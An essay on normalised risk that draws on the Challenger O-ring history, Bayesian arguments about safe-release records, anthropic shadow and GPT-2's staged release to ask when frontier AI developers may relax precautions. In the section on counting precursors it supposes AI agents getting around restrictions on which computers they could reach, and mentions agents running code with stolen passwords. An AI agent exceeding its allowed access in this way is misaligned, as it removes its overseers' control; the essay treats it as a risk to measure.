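# Normalised risk and precaution in the development and use of frontier AI

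## What it means for a risk to become normal

Normalised risk is a known risk that people have come to treat as an ordinary part of their work, so that it no longer prompts a decision. The idea comes from the sociology of accidents, and mostly from the study of one, the loss of the American space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had known for years about the fault that destroyed it. They had measured and recorded the damage the fault caused on earlier flights, and each time they had judged that the shuttle could fly.

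Researchers have begun to ask whether something similar is happening in artificial intelligence. A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the current limit of capability. Deployers are businesses and public bodies that use such a model in their own products or processes, and users are the people who work with the result. An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as running code, browsing the web or sending messages, and can carry out many steps without a person approving each one. Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities require which tests, safeguards or halts. People among the developers, deployers and users know of risks in what they are doing. Finding out whether they still respond to those risks as dangers requires a more precise definition of normalised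 risk than everyday speech provides, and the shuttle is the best source for one.

### The seals on the shuttle's boosters

The space shuttle took off with the help of two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments for NASA. Two rubber O-rings, behind a layer of putty, sealed each joint between segments against the burning gas inside. On 28 January 1986, on the shuttle programme's 25th flight, one of these joints failed and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported that June that no other part of the vehicle was at fault.

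According to the Commission, neither NASA nor Thiokol originally expected hot gas to touch the O-rings, so any burn mark was a departure from the design. The second ring was a backup in case the first one leaked. In a 1977 pressure test, the metal parts of the joint bent apart under load when they should have closed, which cast doubt on the backup. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, objected in writing over the next two years. Thiokol did not think the bending would cause significant problems.

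Damage first appeared on the second flight, in November 1981. Gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches, and nobody reported it at the top-level readiness review for the next launch. In December 1982 Marshall conceded that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened, and moved the joint into the category for parts whose failure alone would destroy the vehicle. NASA required systems that could survive a failure, so officials signed a waiver for the joint in March 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Managers still thought of the second ring as a backup in all but the worst cases.

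In the Commission's table of the first nine flights, only two returned with erosion or heat marks on a ring, though the boosters from another sank before anyone could inspect them. The tenth flight, in February 1984, returned with erosion in two places. Thiokol's engineers then calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and in the laboratory a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion still held. NASA approved the next flight on that margin of about five per cent and accepted that some erosion might occur.

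In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its joints at 53°F, the coldest launch so far. Soot blew past two primary O-rings in the joints between segments, and for the first time heat reached a secondary O-ring. Thiokol told Marshall that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". Its analysis was eighteen pages long at one stage of the readiness review but only one page at the top level, and that page left out the remarks about cold.

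In June, technicians found more serious damage when they took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight. The primary ring had never sealed, and the erosion measured 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, placed a formal launch constraint on the shuttle and then waived it for six flights in a row. Eight of the nine flights from April 1985 to mid-January 1986 came back with some erosion, soot or heat damage to the seals. NASA and Thiokol caused some of this damage themselves. To make sure the rings had seated properly, they had raised the air pressure in a leak test, knowing that the air blew holes in the putty through which hot gas could reach the rubber.

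On 27 January 1986 Thiokol's engineers heard that the next morning's launch would be far colder than any before it. Thirty-four people in three places joined a telephone conference that evening. It ran from 8:45 to 11:15, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which investigated a later shuttle loss. Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had inspected the sooted seals, argued that cold rubber would be too slow to close the gap. He later testified to the Commission that he was asked to quantify his concern and could not. Someone else pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also shown soot. George Hardy of Marshall said that the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against it, and Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

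Thiokol's people then left the line for half an hour. Boisjoly and one colleague kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers reversed the recommendation. Lund later testified that they had ended up trying to prove the motor would not work, and had failed to prove it. When the conference resumed, Marshall asked whether anyone had anything to add, and no one spoke. No one had thought to invite a safety representative to the conference.

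The managers had better evidence in the files, but they compared only the flights that had shown damage and saw no pattern with temperature. The Commission plotted all 24 earlier flights and found that the joints between segments had shown damage on three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above, and on all four at 63°F or below. The joint temperature at launch the next morning was 31°F.

### Following the rules and believing it safe

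The Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted a growing risk apparently because they had got away with it the last time. One of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, called this a kind of Russian roulette. Press accounts settled on a story in which managers knowingly risked lives and broke rules to keep to a schedule.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan recounts in *Theorizing disaster* (2004) that she began with much the same suspicion and chose the case as an example of misconduct. In the thirteenth month of work, she checked three of the alleged rule violations against NASA's procedures and found that NASA had followed the rules in all three cases. The Commission had thought a waiver was a way of ignoring a rule, but it was a signed document recording that an exception had gone through an extra review. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman, appeared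 in the papers for components all over the shuttle because a 1981 procedure required engineers to judge whatever risk remained after they had done all they could. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, published forty years after the accident, Vaughan says the Commission made its error because its members had not understood the terms NASA's managers were using.

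Vaughan's own explanation, set out in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, is the normalisation of deviance, the process by which an organisation redefines departures from its own safety standard as acceptable. The process was a cycle. Engineers found damage, officially recognised it as a possible danger, analysed it and officially accepted it, and the shuttle flew. A safe return then made that acceptance a precedent for the next one. In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, Vaughan (1997) considers the first decision the most important, when people who had expected no damage found some and let it pass. Each later step was small and looked correct on its own.

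The warnings were also easy to discount. Some were mixed, since several clean flights would follow a damaged one. The scorched seals of January 1985 were a weak signal, because they came after three nights of extraordinary cold for Florida and nobody expected such a run again. By the middle of that year erosion had become routine, and engineers took its regularity to mean they understood the joint. Everyone, including the engineers, was under schedule pressure, and the analysis lost detail as it moved up the hierarchy.

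Vaughan concludes that managers followed every launch-decision rule and believed the launch safe. Her most striking evidence for the belief is that each launch day also had an afternoon window. The forecast for that afternoon was 40 to 50°F, so managers who thought the morning dangerous could have waited a few hours. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because an afternoon launch would still have broken Thiokol's 53°F limit, and Vaughan notes that the limit, once accepted, would have applied to every later flight.

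Two other facts fit Vaughan's account poorly. The Commission found that NASA's problem-reporting rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, where apparently nobody knew of this one. Some of the engineers were also plainly frightened. In a July 1985 memorandum, Boisjoly warned Thiokol's management of a catastrophe and loss of life. Vaughan reads "catastrophe" as the bureaucratic label for a category of failure, which it was, but Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which is not bureaucratic language. His colleague Robert Ebeling began a report that October with the word "HELP!" and came to think that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals. He told the Commission that he had said so, but not to the right people.

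Vaughan does not deny that the engineers were worried, but she argues that they kept recommending flight in their formal assessments because a hunch did not count there without numbers to support it. That seems right, and it matters for applying the idea elsewhere, because a risk can become normal in an organisation's official conduct while some of its staff are still deeply worried about it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later sided with Vaughan against Feynman, reasoning that a player of Russian roulette knows that death may be imminent. Vaughan worked on the Board's staff, however, so its view is not independent support for hers.

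### Three conditions

A risk is normalised when people know about it, treat it as routine, and no longer make a decision in response to it. A decision here is a choice between continuing and doing something else, made by someone with the power to stop or change course. Normalised risk is a broader concept than normalisation of deviance, because a danger can become ordinary even where nobody ever wrote a standard to deviate from.

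NASA meets that last condition even though its officials signed many papers about the O-rings, because the question they were considering changed. In March 1984 they asked whether the joint could tolerate erosion at all. By the second half of 1985, as Mulloy explained to the Commission, they asked whether the latest damage lay within past experience, and if it did, nobody had to consider grounding the shuttle. In December Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problem in the tracking system although no fix existed. Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, said he did so because he had been asked to. The readiness papers for Challenger's last flight were several inches thick and did not mention the seals. The cold forecast reopened the matter on the evening before the launch, but by then flying with erosion was the default, and the burden of proof lay on the people who wanted to wait.

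Suppose a surgeon offers an operation that she knows kills two patients in a hundred. Even if she no longer loses sleep over that risk, it still affects her decisions as long as she weighs it against each patient's prospects without surgery and stops to find out why when deaths exceed the expected rate. The risk has become normal when she books a frail patient, whose chance of dying is obviously higher than two per cent, with no more thought than she gave the last patient.

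A driver sees a warning light, reads the manual and decides that the repair can wait until payday. So far this is a choice. A month later, payday has passed and the light is still on. The driver knows what it means and drives to work anyway, so all three conditions hold.

When a company reviews a documented risk and signs it off, it can be hard to tell whether the company decided to accept the risk or just got used to it, because the paperwork can look the same in both cases. The signature records a decision if the reviewers could have refused, judged the risk against a standard fixed beforehand, and wrote down what findings would make them reconsider. If the next year's reviewers only check that things are no worse than what their predecessors approved, the company may have stopped deciding whether the risk is acceptable, even though it still records approvals. An outsider therefore learns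 little about whether the company is making such decisions from the number of reviews it has completed.

Other states of mind lead to the same behaviour. Ignorance is the easiest to distinguish from normalisation. Jesse Moore, the official who chaired the top-level review, did not know about the launch constraint or its six waivers, so the constraint cannot have become normal for him. Another is deliberate acceptance, as in the driver's choice on the first day. Someone who deliberately accepts a danger still sees it as a danger and would decide differently if the facts changed, though the choice may be foolish.

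Habituation is the weakening of a response to a signal that is repeated without consequence, and it requires no reasoning. A driver who no longer notices a warning light has habituated to it. NASA's engineers, by contrast, noticed the O-ring erosion, measured it in thousandths of an inch and reasoned that it was acceptable. Habituation and reasoned acceptance can occur together, though, and Vaughan describes damage so frequent that repetition made it seem less important.

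Risk compensation means taking more risk because one feels protected, as when a driver with better brakes follows the car in front more closely. NASA engineers did this to some extent when they accepted the extra erosion from the leak test, partly because they believed that a well-seated second ring would hold if the first failed. But a risk can also become normal without any such safeguard, because people have lived with it long enough.

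The remaining case is deliberate calculation, in which someone sees the harm clearly, weighs it against the profit and goes ahead. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with Vaughan's account and argues that frontier developers, too, may drift towards failure through ordinary organisational pressures, without anyone acting in bad faith. The paper reasons by analogy from three disasters outside AI, and acknowledges that such cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure. Whether a risk is calculated or normalised still matters in practice, because a large enough fine can deter someone who is weighing harm against profit but does much less to deter people who sincerely think the step is safe.

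### What counts as a precaution

Outsiders can check what people did more easily than what they believed. Vaughan had more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents to draw on, yet what the managers thought is still open to argument. A precautionary response is an action taken to reduce a possible harm before the harm is certain, such as a delay, a test, a restriction or a halt. It is useful as evidence only if records show when it happened, who was responsible and what it changed. Expressions of concern do not qualify, nor does a review that could have only one outcome.

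By this measure NASA was not generally careless. Vaughan notes in *System Effects* that it always halted flights to correct faults that clearly threatened to bring down the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine. Its precaution lapsed on the seals, a problem it had classed as tolerable. Thiokol's task force on the seals, set up in August 1985, counts as a weak response because it only ran a few tests while flights continued. The launch constraint led to extra reviews but did not hold back any launch. Thiokol's first recommendation on the eve of the accident would have counted as a full response if its managers had stood by it.

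To say that normalisation has reduced precaution is therefore to claim that the same kind of signal once drew a stronger response than it does now, and that nothing learned about the hazard in between was enough to justify the difference. Twenty-four safe shuttle returns, for example, gave NASA some evidence about safety, but not much about a failure that might occur once in a hundred flights. At a frontier developer, the responses to compare would be postponing a release after a bad test result, withholding a capability from some users, cutting back an agent's permissions, or stopping a training run. The most informative comparison would be between two models with the same bad result, where the developer held back the first but later released the second and only recorded the result. A published safety framework makes that comparison easier because the developer has stated in advance which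 results should lead to which response.

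## When growing less cautious is justified

A developer that held back one model and later released another with the same bad test result may have had a good reason, such as learning in between that the test overstated the danger. People who never relax a precaution, whatever they learn, spend effort on small hazards that they could spend on large ones. So a drop in caution does not by itself show that a risk has been normalised. It may be a warranted relaxation, which is a reduction in precaution justified by new evidence about the hazard. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the evidence was and how much it could show.

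### Three routes to less precaution

A precaution is worth taking when the expected harm it averts exceeds its cost. Let p be the probability of harm without the precaution, L the size of the loss, r the share of the risk that the precaution removes, and C its cost. The rule is then

p × r × L > C.

A hypothetical company could spend $1 million on extra testing before a release. It estimates a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw that would cause a $500 million loss, and a 50 per cent chance that the testing would catch the flaw in time. The testing would avert $2.5 million of expected harm (0.01 × 0.5 × $500 million), so the company should pay for it.

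Now suppose the company stops testing. It may have found evidence that the chance of a flaw is only 0.2 per cent, so that testing averts an expected loss of $0.5 million but costs $1 million. Or it may have found that the loss would be only $100 million, perhaps because it can now withdraw a faulty model within an hour, which gives the same result. But it may also have stopped testing without changing either estimate, because a 1 per cent chance of losing $500 million no longer bothers anyone. In that case the company has raised the level of risk it accepts without learning anything new about the hazard.

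Accepting more risk can still be reasonable. If a delay would cost the company $3 million instead of $1 million, the testing is no longer worth doing. But the cost of a delay depends on customers and competitors, and evidence about the hazard can't establish it, so someone has to make the decision openly on those grounds. It also matters whose losses are counted, because the company bears the whole cost of a delay while much of the harm may fall on other people. A company that counts only its own losses will underestimate L.

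Evidence can also show that a precaution works less well than people thought, which lowers r. Dropping it may then be right even though the danger hasn't decreased, but the company should look for a better precaution before going without one.

Under the rule, a precaution stops being worthwhile when the probability of disaster falls below C/(rL). That threshold is 1 in 250 for the testing, and 1 in 5,000 for a precaution that costs $100 million and halves the risk of a trillion-dollar disaster. Many people would refuse to put a price on human extinction, but it is still clear that the larger the loss, the lower the probability someone has to establish before relaxing a precaution.

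### What a run of successes can show

The easiest evidence to find is that nothing has gone wrong yet. This is evidence of safety, though not proof, and its strength can be worked out. Barkett and colleagues, by contrast, call it "logically invalid" to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety.

All 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last one returned safely. Someone who knows nothing else about the shuttle might assume that the failure rate is the same on every flight and treat every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). If the rate is p, the chance of 24 safe returns is (1 − p)²⁴, so the record makes high rates implausible. The estimated chance of loss on the next flight is the average of all possible rates, each weighted by its plausibility given the record. After n successes, this is 1/(n + 2), here 1/26, or about 3.8 per cent.

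That is an average, and the true failure rate could be much higher. A rate of about 12 per cent would still produce 24 safe flights in a row one time in twenty, so 12 per cent is the usual 95 per cent upper bound. NASA declared the shuttle "fully operational" after only four launches, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice*. The upper bound was then 53 per cent.

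The uniform prior is artificial because it implies an even chance of losing the first flight, which nobody at NASA believed. Engineers start from tests, calculations and the history of other rockets, and their starting estimates matter a great deal. Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Twenty-four safe flights favour the managers' figure over the engineers' by a factor of only 1.27, so both groups could see the same record and keep their original beliefs. The programme eventually lost two vehicles in 135 flights. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes NASA's former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything", and holds that the agency's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis contributed to the accident.

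The same limits apply to AI. Suppose developers have made 20 releases without a disaster. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 10 per release, a clean run of 20 would happen about 12 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent if the chance were 1 in 1,000. The clean record is therefore real evidence that shifts the odds about eightfold towards the lower figure, and someone who had thought the two equally likely should now be 89 per cent confident of the lower one.

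But the same clean run barely helps to distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000. It has a probability of 98.0 per cent on the first figure and 99.98 per cent on the second, so it shifts the odds by only about 2 per cent and leaves someone who began undecided between the two still undecided. Shifting the odds eightfold would take about 2,100 uneventful releases. For the trillion-dollar disaster above, the precaution stopped being worthwhile at 1 in 5,000, which lies between these two figures. Twenty good releases are therefore strong evidence against recklessly high risk, but almost no evidence on whether that precaution is still worth its cost.

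### When the next release is unlike the last

All of these calculations assume that each release carries the same risk as the one before, which stops being true as models become more capable. A model that can only produce text cannot break into a company's network by its own actions, so a thousand uneventful releases of such models would provide no evidence about the risk from an agent that can run code and use stolen passwords. If only the last five of the 20 releases could have caused the disaster in question, the record contains five relevant trials, and the eightfold shift shrinks to a factor of about 1.7. If the next model is the first that could cause it, there are no relevant trials.

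Releases differ in other ways too. A model with ten times as many users has more opportunities to do harm, while better safeguards could mean that the old record overstates the risk. Some harms also take time to appear, so a release that has been uneventful so far may still cause harm. Anyone who cites the record has to argue that the new model resembles the old ones in the respects that matter. Barkett and colleagues recommend that developers treat past deployments "as precedent rather than proof" and require fresh evidence for each more capable generation. The arithmetic supports that recommendation much better than it supports the charge of invalid logic.

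People's reactions to success can also make the assumption false. Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, argue that repeated success and gradual acclimatisation change what decision-makers believe about the chance of succeeding again. Engineers and managers have different responsibilities and partly inconsistent goals, and as both try to learn from experience, they keep adjusting the system. Starbuck and Milliken call this fine-tuning (in AI, the term means further training a model on chosen data). Each adjustment lowers the chance of success a little, and the adjustments continue until there is a serious failure.

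Estimated risk can fall while the true risk rises. Suppose a plant starts with a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster per run. After every ten safe runs, the managers remove a safeguard that looks unnecessary, and each removal doubles the risk. After fifty safe runs, the true risk is 3.2 per cent, 32 times what it was at the start. A manager using the 1/(n + 2) formula would see the estimate fall from 8.3 per cent after ten runs to 1.9 per cent after fifty, but would be mistakenly counting runs with the safeguards in place as evidence about runs without them. The managers need not have been unusually lucky to get that far, since the plant had a 73 per cent chance of completing all fifty runs without a disaster.

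Starbuck and Milliken based their account on a single case, chosen after it had ended in disaster, so it cannot show how many organisations trim their safety margins and stop in time. It is probably too strong to claim as a general law that organisations keep trimming "until a serious failure occurs". The mechanism still matters for AI, because a developer that shortens its tests because a year was quiet has changed the process that produced the quiet year.

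### Disasters that nobody survives to record

With most hazards, a disaster eventually leads people to raise a risk estimate that was too low. The formula that gave a 3.8 per cent risk of failure before Challenger was lost gives 7.4 per cent once that loss is counted as one failure in 25 flights. But a disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to revise the estimate. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, point out that observers can only find that their own species has survived up to the moment they look. This is an observation selection effect, which means that the conditions for making an observation restrict what the observer can find. Survivors would find no such disaster in their records whether the risk they ran was large or tiny.

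*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that estimates based on past frequencies are systematically too low for catastrophes that destroy observers. Taken to the extreme, this argument would mean that survivors can learn nothing from having survived, so even the eightfold shift from 20 safe releases would vanish if the disaster were human extinction.

*Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford, 2022) gives a good counterexample. Someone plays Russian roulette with one of two guns, picked at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. The player pulls the trigger and survives. Although the player could not have observed any other outcome, it would be strange not to think that this was almost certainly the safer gun. Jonas Moss, a commenter, at first defended the view that the player had learned nothing. Crisford replied by adding a second round. A player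 who had learned nothing would not mind switching guns, but planning from the start to switch gives about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving both rounds, while planning to keep the same gun gives about an even chance.

Thomas (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. Survivors tend to find fewer catastrophes in their past than the true rate would suggest, which is a reason to raise their estimate of that rate. But survival was also more likely if the rate was low, which is a reason to lower the estimate, and the two effects cancel. In an online discussion that Rose (2024) opened under the same title, a commenter, Trammell, gives an example in which the yearly risk of an extinction-causing supervolcano is equally likely to be 1 in 2 or 1 in 10, and the world lasts at most two years. An observer alive in the second year should lower the probability of the higher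 risk from 50 to about 36 per cent. The two main rival theories of how to reason about one's own existence agree on this figure, though they can disagree slightly in more complicated cases, such as those with several inhabited planets.

Trammell also compares the question with rain. Someone who puts the probability of rain in a place at zero because they have never seen it there is certainly underestimating it, but the error has nothing to do with the observer's survival. The estimate should fall as the dry spell lengthens but never reach zero. It seems right to treat a terminal AI disaster the same way. The calculation for 20 releases still holds, though it is still weak at small probabilities.

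Observation selection still matters, because people who rely only on the absence of a disaster so far can only revise their estimates of the risk downwards. Those revisions may be perfectly sound, but nobody would survive a first disaster to learn which were not. Humanity's long survival doesn't show how risky AI is either. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses that history to estimate only the risk from natural hazards, which earlier generations also faced, and leaves out nuclear weapons and climate change. The same limit applies to frontier AI, which did not exist for nearly all of that time.

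### Counting the smaller events

The best substitute for a record of disasters is a record of precursors, smaller events that can lead to a disaster and that people can count before one happens. Multiplying the rate of precursors by the chance that one becomes a disaster gives an estimate of the disaster rate.

A hypothetical company runs AI agents on 100,000 long tasks and finds 50 in which an agent got around a restriction on which computers it could reach, or one in every 2,000 tasks. Its reviewers judge that 1 in 1,000 such cases would end in disaster, so the estimated risk is 1 in 2 million per task. If the company runs a million tasks next year, the expected number of disasters is 0.5, which means about a 39 per cent chance of at least one.

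The absence of any disaster so far is much less informative. It cannot alone rule out, at the 95 per cent level, a rate that would bring 30 disasters next year. It is also consistent with the more alarming reading of the precursors, since a company facing exactly the estimated risk would have had a 95 per cent chance of completing its first 100,000 tasks without a disaster. This record therefore has very little bearing on the decision, although someone will probably cite it when the decision is discussed.

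Fifty events are enough to estimate the rate of escapes to within about 30 per cent, but the 1 in 1,000 chance that an escape leads to disaster is a judgement. If the true figure is 1 in 100, the company should expect five disasters next year. People who are keen to carry on can easily argue for a lower figure. NASA's engineers measured their precursors carefully but still misjudged what the damage could lead to. The company could improve its estimate by letting agents escape into a sealed copy of its network and seeing how far they get. If a new safeguard stopped nine in ten of them before they could do any damage, the estimate would fall about tenfold, and a lighter review of each task might then be justified.

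The conditions under which precursors occur are also informative. *Case study*, a statistics lesson built on the shuttle data, uses O-ring incidents on earlier flights to estimate the chance of another at the temperature on the day of Challenger's last launch. The estimate is imprecise because it extrapolates well below the temperature of the coldest earlier flight, but it accounts for temperature, which set that launch apart and which a count of safe returns leaves out.

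Where there are few precursors, analysts can build an estimate from the parts of a system. The Los Angeles Times article cites a report that the shuttle Discovery had 1,232 parts that could each end a mission by breaking. Even if each had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance that at least one would fail would be 1.22 per cent.

### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 is a good test of these distinctions because in 2019 OpenAI took a precaution with it, looked for evidence about that precaution and then relaxed it in public. OpenAI made GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It released the smallest in February and withheld the others because people might use them to fabricate news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies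 and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released the second model in May, the third in August and the largest in November, and used the time between releases to study risks and share the unreleased models with outside researchers.

By November there was a fair case for releasing the last and largest GPT-2 model. Partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the models. The largest scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the model public since August and 6.07 for the one before that. OpenAI said that the small increase over the August model made it more inclined to release the largest. Its staff had also watched online forums where people organise disinformation and abuse. They found no working tools for misusing GPT-2, but they did find some discussion of misuse, mostly among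 people with little technical understanding, which had declined by mid-May.

Withholding the model was also achieving less. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and one group of students had published a similar model partly to show that it could be done. The value of r in the rule above had therefore fallen. As Solaiman and colleagues put it, "security through obscurity" could no longer work once OpenAI had described the method and released the smaller versions.

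A sceptic could read the same documents as showing that OpenAI kept to its plan despite reasons for caution. In August OpenAI reported that 72 per cent of one group of readers had found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. It said that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models, but in the same announcement it planned to release the full model within a few months. OpenAI thought that a useful detector of machine-written text would need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate, and by November its own had reached about 95 per cent. Another partner had also shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI still released the full model, and one of its stated reasons was to give other developers a test case of a complete staged release, which has no bearing on whether the model was safe.

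The comparison of credibility scores is also weak because OpenAI measured the largest model against one it had released only three months earlier, much as NASA came to compare each damaged seal with the damage on previous flights. When each step is compared only with the last, a series of small increases in risk can pass no matter how large the total becomes. The two largest models also differed mainly in their best outputs, which are the ones a propagandist picking samples by hand would use.

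The forums were also the wrong place to look for the most capable attackers. Finding nothing there was decent evidence about amateurs but nearly worthless as evidence about intelligence services. Solaiman and colleagues say that states and sophisticated criminal groups are hard to observe, and that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to countering them. If its monitoring had, say, a one in ten chance of noticing a state campaign, finding nothing would lower the odds of such a campaign by only a tenth.

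On balance the relaxation seems defensible, mainly because of the replications. OpenAI had also said in August that malicious use of the third model, or a partner's findings, could change its plan, so it had at least named some evidence that might lead it to stop. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, doubted that the original alarm had been necessary. He told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". If he was right, part of the later relaxation corrected an initial estimate of the risk that was too high.

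Staged release divided opinion at the time, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), though some researchers still recommend it. It works only while the developer keeps control of the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run the model. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. A company that has shortened a test can lengthen it again if new evidence calls for it, but it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded, so it needs evidence to justify releasing the weights before it does so.

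## Whether familiarity with a risk reduces precaution: evidence from other hazards

When a company grows less cautious, it has usually learned something in the meantime, so it is hard to tell whether the evidence justified the change. Experimenters can avoid this problem by letting one group get used to taking a risk, then telling both that group and a second one the same facts about the danger and comparing their behaviour. If one group is less cautious, the evidence can't justify the difference, because that group knows nothing the other doesn't.

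Psychologists have run experiments like this with small gambles, and related ones with imaginary hurricanes. Other researchers have compared public opinion across countries or collected accounts of accidents in hospitals, refineries and railways. None of them studied AI, so applying their results to AI developers is an inference.

### Hearing the warning late

The most direct test is *The effect of safe experience on a warnings’ impact* (Barron, Leider and Stack, 2008), which reports five experiments with university students. In the first, 62 people chose between two unmarked buttons 100 times. One button always paid 10 cents. The other paid 13 cents, but each press carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $15 instead. Some participants, chosen at random, read a warning about this risk before they began. The others read it after 50 presses, with an added sentence saying that the risk had been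 present from the start.

From the 51st press onwards, everyone had read the same warning. Someone who updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule would reach the same estimate of the risk whichever order the information came in. There were psychological reasons to expect a late warning to have either more or less effect than an early one. People often give extra weight to what they heard most recently, but they also tend to remember the first items on a list best.

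The warning had less effect when it came late. Before reading it, the late group had pressed the risky button 84 per cent of the time. Afterwards they pressed it less, but still 19 per cent more often than the people who had been warned at the start. This is thin evidence on its own, since chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The two groups had also seen different outcomes, because those warned at the start pressed the risky button less in the first half and so saw fewer of its 13-cent payouts.

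In a second experiment, with 67 people, Barron and colleagues showed participants after every press what both buttons would have paid, so everyone saw the same 50 pairs of results. The gap was wider than in the first experiment. In the second half, the late group chose the risky button 80 per cent of the time and the early group 53 per cent. Both experiments had excluded the few participants who met the $15 loss, who might have been the keenest gamblers. In a third experiment, with 46 people, nobody learned of a loss until the end, so the analysis could include everyone. The figures were 71 per cent for the late group and 46 per cent for the early group.

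Habit explains part of the gap. The longer people had stayed with one button, the more likely they were to press it again, and just after the late warning this accounted for about four-fifths of the gap. The effect of habit faded quickly, but the gap did not close. Barron and colleagues attribute between 70 and 90 per cent of the average gap over the second half to the late group giving less weight to the warning itself. They also considered whether people had got used to 13 cents, so that 10 cents felt like a loss, but standard models of loss aversion could account for only a small fraction of the effect.

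In the fourth experiment, 60 people spent the first half watching results from both buttons without choosing, and then began to play. The timing of the warning made no significant difference. An early warning apparently protects people only if they have to act on it at once. Even participants who read the warning first chose the risky button 77 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 50 per cent among early readers in the other experiments. This suggests that merely watching a run of harmless results can weaken the effect of a warning people have already read. The comparison with the other experiments is less secure than the others, however, because the participants were not in the same experiment.

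### Whether the late group took too much risk

The risky button paid more on average, about 11.5 cents a press against 10 for the safe button. Pressing it 100 times gave roughly a 90 per cent chance of earning $13 but otherwise usually meant losing about $2 overall, while 100 presses of the safe button guaranteed $10. Sensible people could choose either, so although the experiments show that caution depended on the order in which people learned things, they do not by themselves show that the late group was reckless.

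Barron and colleagues tried to settle this with a fifth experiment, in which 50 people read a full description of both buttons and committed in advance to 100 plays. They chose the risky button for only about a quarter of the plays. This suggests that the early warning had moved people towards what they would choose with full information, and that those warned late were taking more risk than they wanted.

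That reading is reasonable, but it assumes that people show their true preference when they choose from a written description. Earlier research had found that people give a rare event too much weight when they read about it and too little when they learn about it by experience. So the people in the fifth experiment may have been too cautious. It is much harder to defend the behaviour of both the late group and the early group, because they faced the same facts. The late group had learned almost nothing from the 50 safe presses, since with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss on each press, 50 presses will all be safe about 95 per cent of the time.

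Other experimenters have failed to find this pattern. Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2017), in *What influences the impact of warning labels in decisions from description-plus-experience*, expected that people with more experience of a gamble would have stronger habits and take less notice of a warning label. But the amount of earlier experience made no difference to how people behaved once the label appeared. Both results could be right if going from no experience to some matters most and further experience changes little. That is a guess, but for now the finding is a good reason not to assume that caution keeps declining with every uneventful month.

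The same researchers found that a warning label could even increase risk-taking. *Warning* (2026), a paper in the Journal of Behavioral Decision Making, offers an explanation. A warning draws attention to behaviour that some people would never otherwise have thought of. If that behaviour usually turns out well, as texting at the wheel does, those who try it will do it more over time, because people who learn from experience give too little weight to rare outcomes. Three experiments, on risky clicks, danger zones and misinformation, supported these predictions.

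This result is evidence against the idea that an early warning is always the remedy. But it is consistent with Barron and colleagues' finding on safe experience, since in both cases a run of good outcomes makes people more willing to take a risk they have read about.

### Patients and downloaders

The laboratory stakes were $15, but Barron and colleagues also point to a possible parallel in which people's health was at stake. By 1995, about five million Americans had used the stomach drug cisapride. That year the Food and Drug Administration ordered a "black-box" warning, its strongest kind, after 61 reported incidents, four of them deaths. Use then fell by 17 per cent among first-time users but rose by 2 per cent among repeat users.

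The difference is in the expected direction, but patients were not randomly assigned to be new or repeat users. Repeat users knew that the drug relieved their symptoms. They had also taken it without harm, which is some evidence that they were not among the people it endangered. Some of their persistence may therefore have been justified, unlike the late group's persistence with the risky button.

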